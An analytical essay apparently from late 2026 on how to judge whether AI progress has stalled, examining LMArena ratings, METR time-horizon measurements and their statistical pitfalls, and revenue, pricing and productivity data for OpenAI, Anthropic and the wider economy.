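Training a small model on more Arena data doubled its win rate against a rival on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, but did not improve its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. LMArena pointed out that a language model, not people, judges ArenaHard. A leading lab with plenty of its own chat data would also gain less than this small model did. The experiment shows that developers can train for the site's prompts, but it does not show how much of any company's rating comes from doing so.

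For comparisons across several years, retired models may be a bigger problem. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in votes. Meanwhile, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A model from 2023 keeps the rating it earned on 2023's questions, so the link between old and new leaders is weaker than it appears on a single scale.

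LMArena changed several of its methods after the criticism. Since July 2025 it has given less weight to matchups that appear very often. Since September 2025 it has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until it has enough votes from after the model's release. In May 2026 it also began counting votes from a new source with longer and harder prompts, so ratings from before and after that month are based on somewhat different prompts.

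### Llama 4 and the style of an answer

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1,417 on LMArena. Willison reproduces the announcement, which attributes the score to "an experimental chat version". This was not the version the public could download. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental model's answers as longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the model for human preference.

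The downloadable version of Llama 4 Maverick ranks 260th on the November 2026 board, below two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models in the ECI at the time of its release, so it was a reasonable model but not a leading one. A company whose models had stopped improving could have raised its rating the same way.

Arena can correct for style by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

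ln(odds that A wins) = ln(π_A) − ln(π_B) + γ × (style of A − style of B)

Here "style" could be the length of the answer, and the software estimates γ from the votes along with the strengths. If longer answers win more often than the models' other results would predict, γ accounts for that advantage, so it doesn't raise the ratings. Stanford HAI's figures, including the 98-point rise to March 2026, already include this correction, so longer answers alone are unlikely to explain that rise. The correction works only for features that Arena measures, such as length or formatting, and not for others, such as flattery. It can also overcorrect, since some long answers win because they are more thorough.

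### Claims that votes can settle

*Why machines will still not rule the world*, a sceptical paper from 2026, concludes that preference boards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical queries. This is slightly overstated, because Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with expert raters' votes. But they compared models from early 2024, and voters who could spot those models' wrong answers may miss errors from stronger models.

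The votes are still the best evidence on claims about what ordinary users notice. Suppose someone says that people who chat with the best models could hardly tell the November 2026 models from the March ones. An expected vote share of 53% supports that claim, and it comes from blind comparisons by many people. The same figure is weak evidence of whether models got better at proving theorems or finding bugs, because most visitors don't ask for such things and many couldn't judge the result.

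Crowdsourced preference ratings are even less informative about work that takes hours. In June 2026, Arena opened a separate leaderboard for AI agents that combines votes with records of what users do, such as whether they download the files an agent made or have to ask it to try again.

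## The length of tasks AI agents can complete

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks an agent can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. The chart of these horizons by release date is probably the best-known evidence that AI has not stalled. Nathan Witkin, who attacks the chart in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, concedes that researchers, engineers and businesspeople post it constantly, and that it introduced many people to the idea that AI would matter a great deal.

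### From timed people to a horizon

According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them as they complete tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take 20, 40 and 80 minutes, the length is the cube root of 20 × 40 × 80, which is 40 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR has no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for those.

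The agent then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's horizon, α is the slope and σ is the logistic curve from the ECI formula. The software searches for the h and α that best fit the agent's passes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so the predicted chance of success is 50%.

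Suppose an agent passes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The odds reach 1 to 1 at the midpoint between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale, which is √(15 × 240) = 60 minutes, so the horizon is one hour. The natural logarithm of the odds falls by 2.77 between the two lengths, and the logarithm of the length rises by the same amount, so the slope is 1. The curve then gives success rates of 67% on half-hour tasks, 33% on two-hour tasks and 11% on eight-hour tasks.

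A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon can also have a chance of success far from 50% on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon therefore depends heavily on which tasks of each length METR happened to include.

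### The trend since 2019

METR's March 2025 paper found that the length of tasks the best AI agents can complete, called their time horizon, had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or 3.3-fold a year. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated that the doubling time had fallen from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 days in 2025. Epoch AI also found faster progress among reasoning models on metrics including the time horizon.

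In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the update, calculated that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes that the old and new sets share 155 tasks, so results from one can't independently confirm results from the other.

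*METR Time Horizons* also predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable part of spending on compute. There was no sign of this by 20 November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, again a factor of ten a year. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

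The same update included tasks that need judgment, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's employees considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, one of the sceptics who had questioned the link between capability and usefulness in 2024, wasn't surprised. These results show that the models are weak at such work, but not that they have stopped improving. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

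For half a year before that update, the public chart could have misled someone looking for a plateau. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and then added no more models to it until that update. Models kept improving on other measures over the summer, but METR's tasks were too short to show it. Lee (2026) had suggested in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the chart might soon be obsolete.

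### Straight lines that become exponentials

A hypothetical test has ten tasks that take a person 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 minutes. Each year's best model solves two more of them than the previous year's.

| Year | Tasks solved | Longest task solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 10 | 8 minutes |
| 2 | 6 of 10 | 32 minutes |
| 3 | 8 of 10 | 2 hours 8 minutes |

The score rises in a straight line and the task length rises exponentially, although both come from the same models and answers. METR's formula does the same conversion. It has the same form as the ECI formula, σ(α(C − D)), with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. If capability rises by a fixed amount each year, so does log h, which means h is multiplied by a fixed factor each year.

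Nguyen and Fithian found this pattern in METR's real data. They estimated each model's ability from all of its results, and after rescaling, these estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The same results can therefore be plotted as an exponential rise in horizons or a straight-line rise in ability.

The exponential trend in task length is still real. The hours come from timing people on the tasks, and each generation of models could have added two hours to the horizon instead of multiplying it. "Exponential progress" is a fair description of task length, but as a description of ability it has no more support than "linear progress", for the same reason as on the ECI.

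Whether progress appears to be slowing can also depend on the unit. Suppose the best horizon goes from 1 hour to 8 and then to 32 in successive years. Measured in hours, the yearly gain more than triples, from 7 to 24. Measured in doublings, progress slows by a third, from three doublings in the first year to two in the second. People who cite the chart to dispute the claim that AI has hit a wall usually mean doublings, and should say so. On that scale, a constant doubling time means steady progress, however steep the curve looks in hours. The evidence that progress has sped up is the fall in doubling time from seven months to 3.6.

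### One jump: Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6

METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. At the old pace of doubling every seven months, an increase that large would have taken nine months.

In January 2026, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this forecast already felt much too conservative. But the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra did not take the estimate literally. The 27-hour horizon METR reported in November is close to the original forecast, although it was measured on different tasks.

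The jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 looks smaller as a change in success rates. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.6 for its success curve. If Opus 4.5 had the same slope, the chance of completing an eight-hour task rose from 43% to 56%. A curve this gentle stays close to 50% over a wide range of task lengths, so a modest change in success rates greatly changes the length at which it crosses 50%.

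A few tasks had a large effect on the measured horizon of Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published an analysis by Alexander Barry that removed the 34 tasks with public descriptions, about 15% of the set. The horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons moved by only 5 to 10%. Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine learning research tasks. On one, training a small chatbot, Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are legitimate. Without them, though, the two models' horizons differ by a factor of only about 1.5, which implies a doubling time of four to five months, close to the trend at the time.

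Barry also found that better results can produce a shorter horizon. When he changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, the model occasionally fails tasks that should be trivial. A steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so the fit flattens the curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper and cross 50% at a shorter length.

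This casts little doubt on which model is better. But a single pair of releases is poor evidence that progress has sped up sharply, and it would be equally poor evidence of a stall if the next model had the same horizon.

### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too. This changes the dates at which agents reach a given horizon, but not the doubling time. For example, if METR's timings are all twice as long as they should be, horizons of 2, 4 and 8 hours are really 1, 2 and 4 hours, and each is still double the one before.

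METR treats a task's length as exactly known and ignores attempts in which people failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in task length through to the time horizons and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, or a little over four months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. An error of that size matters to a company deciding what to delegate to an agent today, but it hardly affects a judgment about whether progress has stopped.

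Errors that vary with task length distort the trend more. METR may have given its longer tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. If so, those tasks look shorter than they are, and recent models, whose horizons depend on them, look worse than they are, so the real trend would be faster than the published one. Noise in the timings can instead make recent models look better, because the tasks that appear longest are more likely to be overestimates. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of the true length. Correcting for this noise might cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, with little effect on models before Opus 4.5.

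Combining estimates from different task sets is riskier still. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, and the best figure by November was 27 hours, but that was measured on the new tasks. Combining the two figures gives a doubling time of almost eight months, which could be mistaken for proof that agents' progress slowed sharply in 2026. The February estimate is also uncertain. Barry's correction for noisy timings, applied to the private tasks alone, gives 5 hours and 20 minutes, which would make the doubling time less than four months. A claim about the trend needs estimates that use the same tasks and method for every model compared.

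Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. They replaced the line with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data, and fitted it to 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

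Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting better than METR's approach did, mostly for models of GPT-4's era with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods nearly agreed. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that longer tasks could bring new flat or steep stretches in the curve. On a steep stretch, a small increase in human time would mean a large increase in difficulty. Models could then keep improving at the same rate while their horizons barely grew, which would look the same as stalled progress.

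The choice of the logistic curve has only a modest effect on the estimated horizons. Barry tried about a dozen ways of fitting Opus 4.6's results, and the resulting 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and compared the logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves ranked models similarly and gave similar horizons.

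In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four plausible trajectories to METR's data and found that they matched it equally well but diverged strongly beyond the period it covers. The data is enough to refute a claim that agents stopped improving in 2025, but not to rule out a slowdown in 2027.

METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields, though the length of tasks AI can complete differs widely between them. In a comment published by Transformer, Witkin replies that these trends have the same weaknesses as the original: annotators guessed many of the task times, the tasks are unrealistic, and the labs train heavily for all of them. In some fields, the time a task takes people is also a poor predictor of whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that the two are only weakly correlated on video-understanding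 tasks, so a time horizon would mean little there. The trend is well supported for well-specified software work, but much less so for office work in general.

### Half the time, or four times in five

Many users need an agent that succeeds more often than half the time, so METR also publishes 80% horizons. Setting P to 0.8 in the formula gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/α)

With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and a gentler slope widens the gap. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, so the first was about five and a half times as long. For Opus 4.6, METR's analysis implies a 50% horizon of 12 hours, about ten times as long as the 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

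Those figures suggest that agents became better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold and the 80% horizon almost threefold. But much of the widening gap between the two horizons comes from how the curve is fitted. METR (2026) warns that the horizons aren't independent, because both come from a single curve with two adjustable numbers, fitted to tasks of all lengths. An agent's improvement on very long tasks can flatten the curve, which lowers its 80% horizon even though it has not become worse at any task.

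When Barry gave all models the same slope, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 was about five times its 80% horizon, a ratio similar to GPT-5's. The shared slope also predicted results on unseen task families better than any of the alternatives. A claim that reliability has stopped improving while task length has grown should therefore be supported by success rates on short tasks, rather than by the ratio of two points on a fitted curve.

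Higher thresholds are even harder to measure. The fitted curve for Opus 4.6 gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, which mostly reflects how poorly the curve fits very easy tasks. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

A fixed threshold may also be unfair to AI on long tasks, because people fail at those more often too. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues for comparing models' success rates with those of humans at each task length, and finds faster progress with this method. The resulting horizons can be absurd, like the one in the title, and the author accepts that they are sensitive to the quality of the human data.

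### Horizons in the companies' own work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. For comparison with real work, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often the company's agents finished research tasks without human help.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
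|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

If the midpoint of each band in the table represents the whole band, METR's formula gives a rough 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. These horizons are far below METR's figures, but they grew fast, with a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes, though this result is weaker because it extends the curve well below the shortest tasks in the table.

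Ramez Naam, who writes a technology newsletter, made a more detailed comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam found that 80% horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the projection was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios put the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the projections implied.

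Naam records three objections. One concerns the conversion of ECI scores into horizons, which the comparison uses because METR's old tasks could not measure the newest models. The conversion magnifies small errors. If the index rises 14 points a year and horizons double every 3.6 months, about four points correspond to one doubling, so the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's score alone covers a threefold range of horizons.

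METR's November report suggests that the conversion gives too high a figure. METR measured *50%* horizons of up to 27 hours, almost the same as Naam's projection for 80% horizons. If 80% horizons are five to ten times shorter than 50% ones, the best models' 80% horizons would be roughly 3 to 5 hours. That is still about 13 to 27 times OpenAI's internal figure, but far less than 133 times. This correction is only approximate because METR's new tasks are harder than its old ones.

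Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so OpenAI's internal results would be weak evidence about the best agents. This could explain part of the 133-fold gap, which compares the best model from any company with OpenAI's own work. It can't explain the 33-fold gap, because for that figure Naam matched the projection to the model in use. Anthropic has not published comparable data.

The remaining objection is that real assignments may include some that no agent could complete alone, for example because it lacks access to a system or the request is too vague. If a fifth of the tasks are like that, even a perfect agent can't complete more than 80% of them all. The table shows what October's horizons would be on the feasible tasks if a given share of the tasks in each band were impossible.

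| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 77 minutes |

An unknown share of impossible tasks could thus change the 80% horizon by a factor of almost five and the 50% horizon by a factor of about two and a half. This sensitivity is the more damaging objection to Naam's ratios, which all use the 80% threshold. Accounting for impossible tasks still wouldn't make the benchmark figures a good guide to daily work, since an employer also has to deal with vague requests and missing access.

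Some of the gap comes simply from whose working time is counted. METR counts the hours a capable newcomer with little knowledge of the project would need, and someone who knows the code might finish the same task much faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume an experienced employee, one of its hours contains more work than one of METR's. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

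A claim about task length needs a success rate, even when the data are good. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report with the same main title, announced that the company had built an automated research intern. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Extending the curve fitted to October's figures gives a success rate of about 17% on three-day tasks without human help. The two reports are compatible, because human direction and a well-defined task both make success more likely, and "can carry out" sets no minimum rate.

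## Revenue, usage and economic effects

People pay for what is useful to them, so revenue weights each AI ability by what customers will pay for it, and the unit can be understood without a theory of intelligence. An agent that finishes half of its assignments may or may not be worth its price, and its customers decide that each time they renew. Because dollars have a true zero and no upper limit, "three times the revenue" has a clearer meaning than "three times as capable", and revenue can't saturate as a benchmark does. A developer also can't raise revenue by training on leaked test questions. Once a company offers shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November 2026, it faces legal penalties for reporting false figures.

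Revenue growth is hard to attribute to better models, because a price cut, a larger sales team or a competitor's bad release can also add a billion dollars of sales.

### Users, use per user and price

Revenue is the product of three quantities:

revenue = users × use per user × price per unit of use

In this invented example every quantity starts at 100, and revenue is the same a year later in all three cases.

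| After a year | Users | Use per user | Price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Half the users have left and the rest use twice as much | 50 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Total use has grown thirteenfold while the price collapsed | 200 | 650 | 7.7 | 100 |

Only the first row looks like stagnation, and even there the models may have improved without anyone paying more for it.

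User counts are the easiest of these measures to find, but they are a poor guide to capability. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, according to Muppidi's *OpenAI Hits $12 Billion in Annualized Revenue*, and 1.2 billion in November 2026, according to Sacra, which cites the head of OpenAI's consumer products. Growth has to slow as a product runs out of people to reach, whether or not the models keep getting better. The count also treats someone who wants one recipe a week the same as a programmer who runs agents all day.

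Use per user is a closer measure of usefulness, since people return to tools that work. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. But companies often count use in tokens, and the number of tokens needed for the same work varies between models. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens to answer a question that an older model answered in fifty. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that the tokenizer in recent Claude models turns the same text into about 30% more tokens. At a fixed price per token, the customer's bill and recorded use both rise by about 30% for the same work. Bad answers can also raise use, because people have to ask again.

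A model's price depends on competition as much as on quality. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier models, so a developer can't charge a premium for a given ability for long.

OpenAI's own figures allow a rough version of this split. Between mid-2025 and November 2026, its annualized revenue grew from $12 billion to about $50 billion, a factor of 4.2, while ChatGPT's weekly users grew by a factor of 1.7. Revenue per weekly user therefore rose from about $17 a year to about $42. Some of that revenue comes from businesses that build on OpenAI's models and may not be counted among ChatGPT's users. The growth wasn't just due to more people using ChatGPT, but these figures can't separate the effect of better models from that of better selling to companies.

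### What flat revenue means when prices fall

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes Epoch AI's study of the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Across the benchmarks, the cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to a roughly thirteenfold fall in a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08).

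If customers kept buying the same capability and sellers passed on the whole saving, flat revenue would mean that usage had risen to about 13 times its starting level after a year, or about one and a half times after two months.

Neither condition holds very well. Many customers spend the saving on a better model, and most people don't pay the lowest price available for a given score. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed 21,024 posted prices. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year. The price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), entirely because new models offered more capability at similar prices. This constant-capability price didn't fall at all from January to July 2026.

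With a 40% fall in price, flat revenue over a year would mean that use had grown to 1.7 times its earlier level, far less than 13 times. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Roodman and Bye's figure follows the cheapest option and includes savings from models that need fewer tokens to reach an answer. Zhu's covers list prices per token across the market. Zhu also couldn't establish a fall in the price per completed task, but had usable token counts for too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch AI's figure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports a rate between the two, with the price of a given benchmark score falling five- to tenfold a year.

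Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given performance level falls about 75-fold a year when that level is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. To keep revenue steady, a company that sells mostly cutting-edge answers therefore needs a much larger rise in use than one that sells routine summaries.

### Two flat months in a year of tripling

Booked revenue is what a company records for sales in a period that has ended. Annualized revenue, also called run-rate revenue, projects recent sales over a full year. Companies typically multiply the latest month by 12 (Willison, 2026). *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes OpenAI's more complicated measure as income from active subscriptions plus a projection of customers' future usage, based on recent usage.

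OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. Yet The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) put booked third-quarter revenue at almost three times the figure a year earlier. The table compares these figures with Gizmodo's booked figures for early 2026 and Reuters's annualized figure for the end of 2025. Its last column shows the result if each pace lasted a year.

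| Window | Kind of revenue | Change | Pace over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | Booked | Almost threefold | Almost × 3 |
| First to second quarter of 2026 | Booked | $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion | × 1.9 |
| Second to third quarter of 2026 | Booked | $6.7 billion to about $10 billion | × 5 |
| End of December 2025 to end of November 2026 | Annualized | $21.4 billion to about $50 billion | × 2.5 |
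| End of September to end of November 2026 | Annualized | Roughly none | × 1 |

Anyone can support a headline by picking a single row. Growth of about 50% followed a slow second quarter that had looked like the start of a stall. In the spring, reports that OpenAI had missed its revenue and user targets took tens of billions of dollars off the value of its suppliers and investors (The Next Web, *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*). Two flat months in the autumn are better evidence of a stall than one missed target, but a single large contract could still change that conclusion.

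Annualized revenue and booked revenue can show different trends over the same months. If OpenAI's annualized revenue stays at $50 billion through December, the company will book about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter. That is 25% more than in the third quarter, much of which came before the run rate reached $50 billion. Booked revenue would therefore grow in the fourth quarter while the run rate was flat, and would show the stall only in early 2027.

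Forlini reports that the November figure was also about 20% below OpenAI's internal expectations, which implies a target near $62 billion. Missing that target does not by itself show that OpenAI failed to grow.

The reported cause further weakens the link to capability. According to the Journal's sources, customers' poor reception of GPT-6.2 was at least partly to blame. But a poor reception doesn't show that a model is less capable than its predecessors. Forlini quotes an early tester who hated parts of GPT-6.2 and didn't recommend it over a rival's model for coding, but thought it excelled in a few areas. Google's new model was also taking market share. A company can build its best model yet without increasing sales if a competitor's model is better or nicer to use.

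### The missing $20 billion

In September 2026, several news outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the difference comes from two ways of accounting for sales through partners, not from lost sales. Both methods follow accepted accounting rules.

Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, which keeps $20. Under gross accounting, the AI company records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. Under net accounting, it records $80 of revenue. It has $80 left either way. Anthropic records such sales gross, and OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure came from an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method so that investors could compare the two companies.

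Mixing the methods would produce large false trends. OpenAI had passed $40 billion in August, so a chart that used the $70 billion figure for September would show a rise of up to 75% in a month. If the chart then used $50 billion for November, it would show a fall of almost 30%.

Comparisons between companies are also less reliable. In the third quarter, Anthropic booked $17 billion and OpenAI about $10 billion. If OpenAI's quarterly revenue were grossed up by the same ratio as its annualized revenue, it would be about $14 billion, and Anthropic's lead would shrink by more than half.

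### Anthropic's filing

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic's amended prospectus, which are more reliable than leaked run rates. The first-quarter figure below is calculated from the second-quarter growth rate Nolan gives.

| Quarter | Booked revenue | Added since previous quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $1.4 billion | | |
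| First, 2026 | about $4.8 billion | | |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $6.8 billion | 144% |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion | 47% |

Revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier, but growth had slowed sharply since the previous quarter, in dollars as well as in percentages. Collins (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, points out that this was the first quarter covered by the filing in which revenue grew by fewer dollars than in the quarter before. Still, growth of 47% a quarter would multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year.

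Lower prices explain only a little of the slowdown. Anthropic estimated that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52%, still far below 144%.

METR's assessment, covering much the same period, found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Sales growth fell by two-thirds between two quarters, with no sign of a comparable fall in technical progress. Revenue had been catching up with demand for several successful products at once, and no company can keep growing by 144% a quarter for long. At that rate, Anthropic's sales would have exceeded US GDP in about two years.

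### Adoption and productivity

If AI is useful, its effects should eventually appear in the accounts of the firms that buy and use it, but survey estimates of how many firms use it vary widely. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a sample of 1.2 million firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks to help produce goods or services. In mid-2025, 9% said they had (DeLong, 2025, *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*). Ten months later, the AI Index published a figure of 88% of organisations, but growth alone can't explain the difference. The Census question excludes firms that only experimented or last used AI a month ago, and most American firms are very small. If a chart joined the two figures, most of the increase it showed would come from changing the survey.

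The broadest economic measure is labour productivity, the value of what an average worker produces in an hour. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) reports the growth in output per hour over the year to the third quarter, which was at the low end of the range of the past two years. Baker's *AI Is Hiding from the Productivity Data* had also found no surge in August. Even a surge might not have come from AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* attributes recent gains mainly to firms shedding workers they had kept on in 2020 and 2021, because the pattern across industries fits that explanation better than a benefit from technology.

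Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote in October 2026 that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to corporate America outside technology. *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the evidence that inflation-adjusted revenue per worker and profit margins had risen at the seven largest technology companies but stayed flat at the other 493 or so in the S&P 500 share index. The seven companies' margins rose from about 15% to 25% between early 2023 and early 2026, while the others' stayed around 10% (Fortune, 2026). Slok also saw no gain from AI in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain.

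Flat margins are weak evidence that AI doesn't help. If every insurer uses AI to process claims for 5% less, competition pushes premiums down, customers keep the saving and margins return to where they were. Revenue per worker can stay flat for the same reason, even though each worker handles more claims. Total factor productivity is the strongest part of Slok's case because statisticians try to remove the effect of falling prices from it.

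In *AI is everywhere except in the data* (Ma, 2026), Slok allows that AI may follow a J-curve, in which productivity first stagnates or dips and later climbs. Firms pay early for software, training and reorganised work, and benefit later. Regulation, data protection and the need to fit AI into existing workflows all lengthen the delay. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, likewise expects the investment to raise productivity and profits eventually.

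Early effects on productivity are also hard to see. If AI makes a tenth of all workers 20% more productive over four years, output per hour across the economy rises by 2%, or half a percentage point a year. Ordinary variation in the statistics could easily hide that. But people can blame any disappointing number on a lag, so anyone who makes that argument should say when the gains ought to appear and in which industries.

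The other reply is that official statistics mismeasure AI output. US statisticians mostly track software prices by following each product's own price, and Zhu found that this method misses most of the fall in AI prices. Suppose spending on AI services rises by 50%. If statisticians record a 7% fall in price, they calculate that the quantity grew by 61%. If the true fall was 40%, the quantity grew by 150%. But this error applies to a small industry. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is well below half a percent of US output, even if every customer were American. Better price statistics could therefore add a little to measured growth, but they couldn't reveal a large unrecorded rise in output among insurers and retailers.

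GDP growth is no better as evidence of what AI can do. Much of AI's recent contribution to that growth came from building data centres and from shareholders spending some of their gains. Lichtenberg reports that Hatzius expects this boost to peak in late 2026 or early 2027. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the models it later runs prove useful.

### From losses to a technical wall

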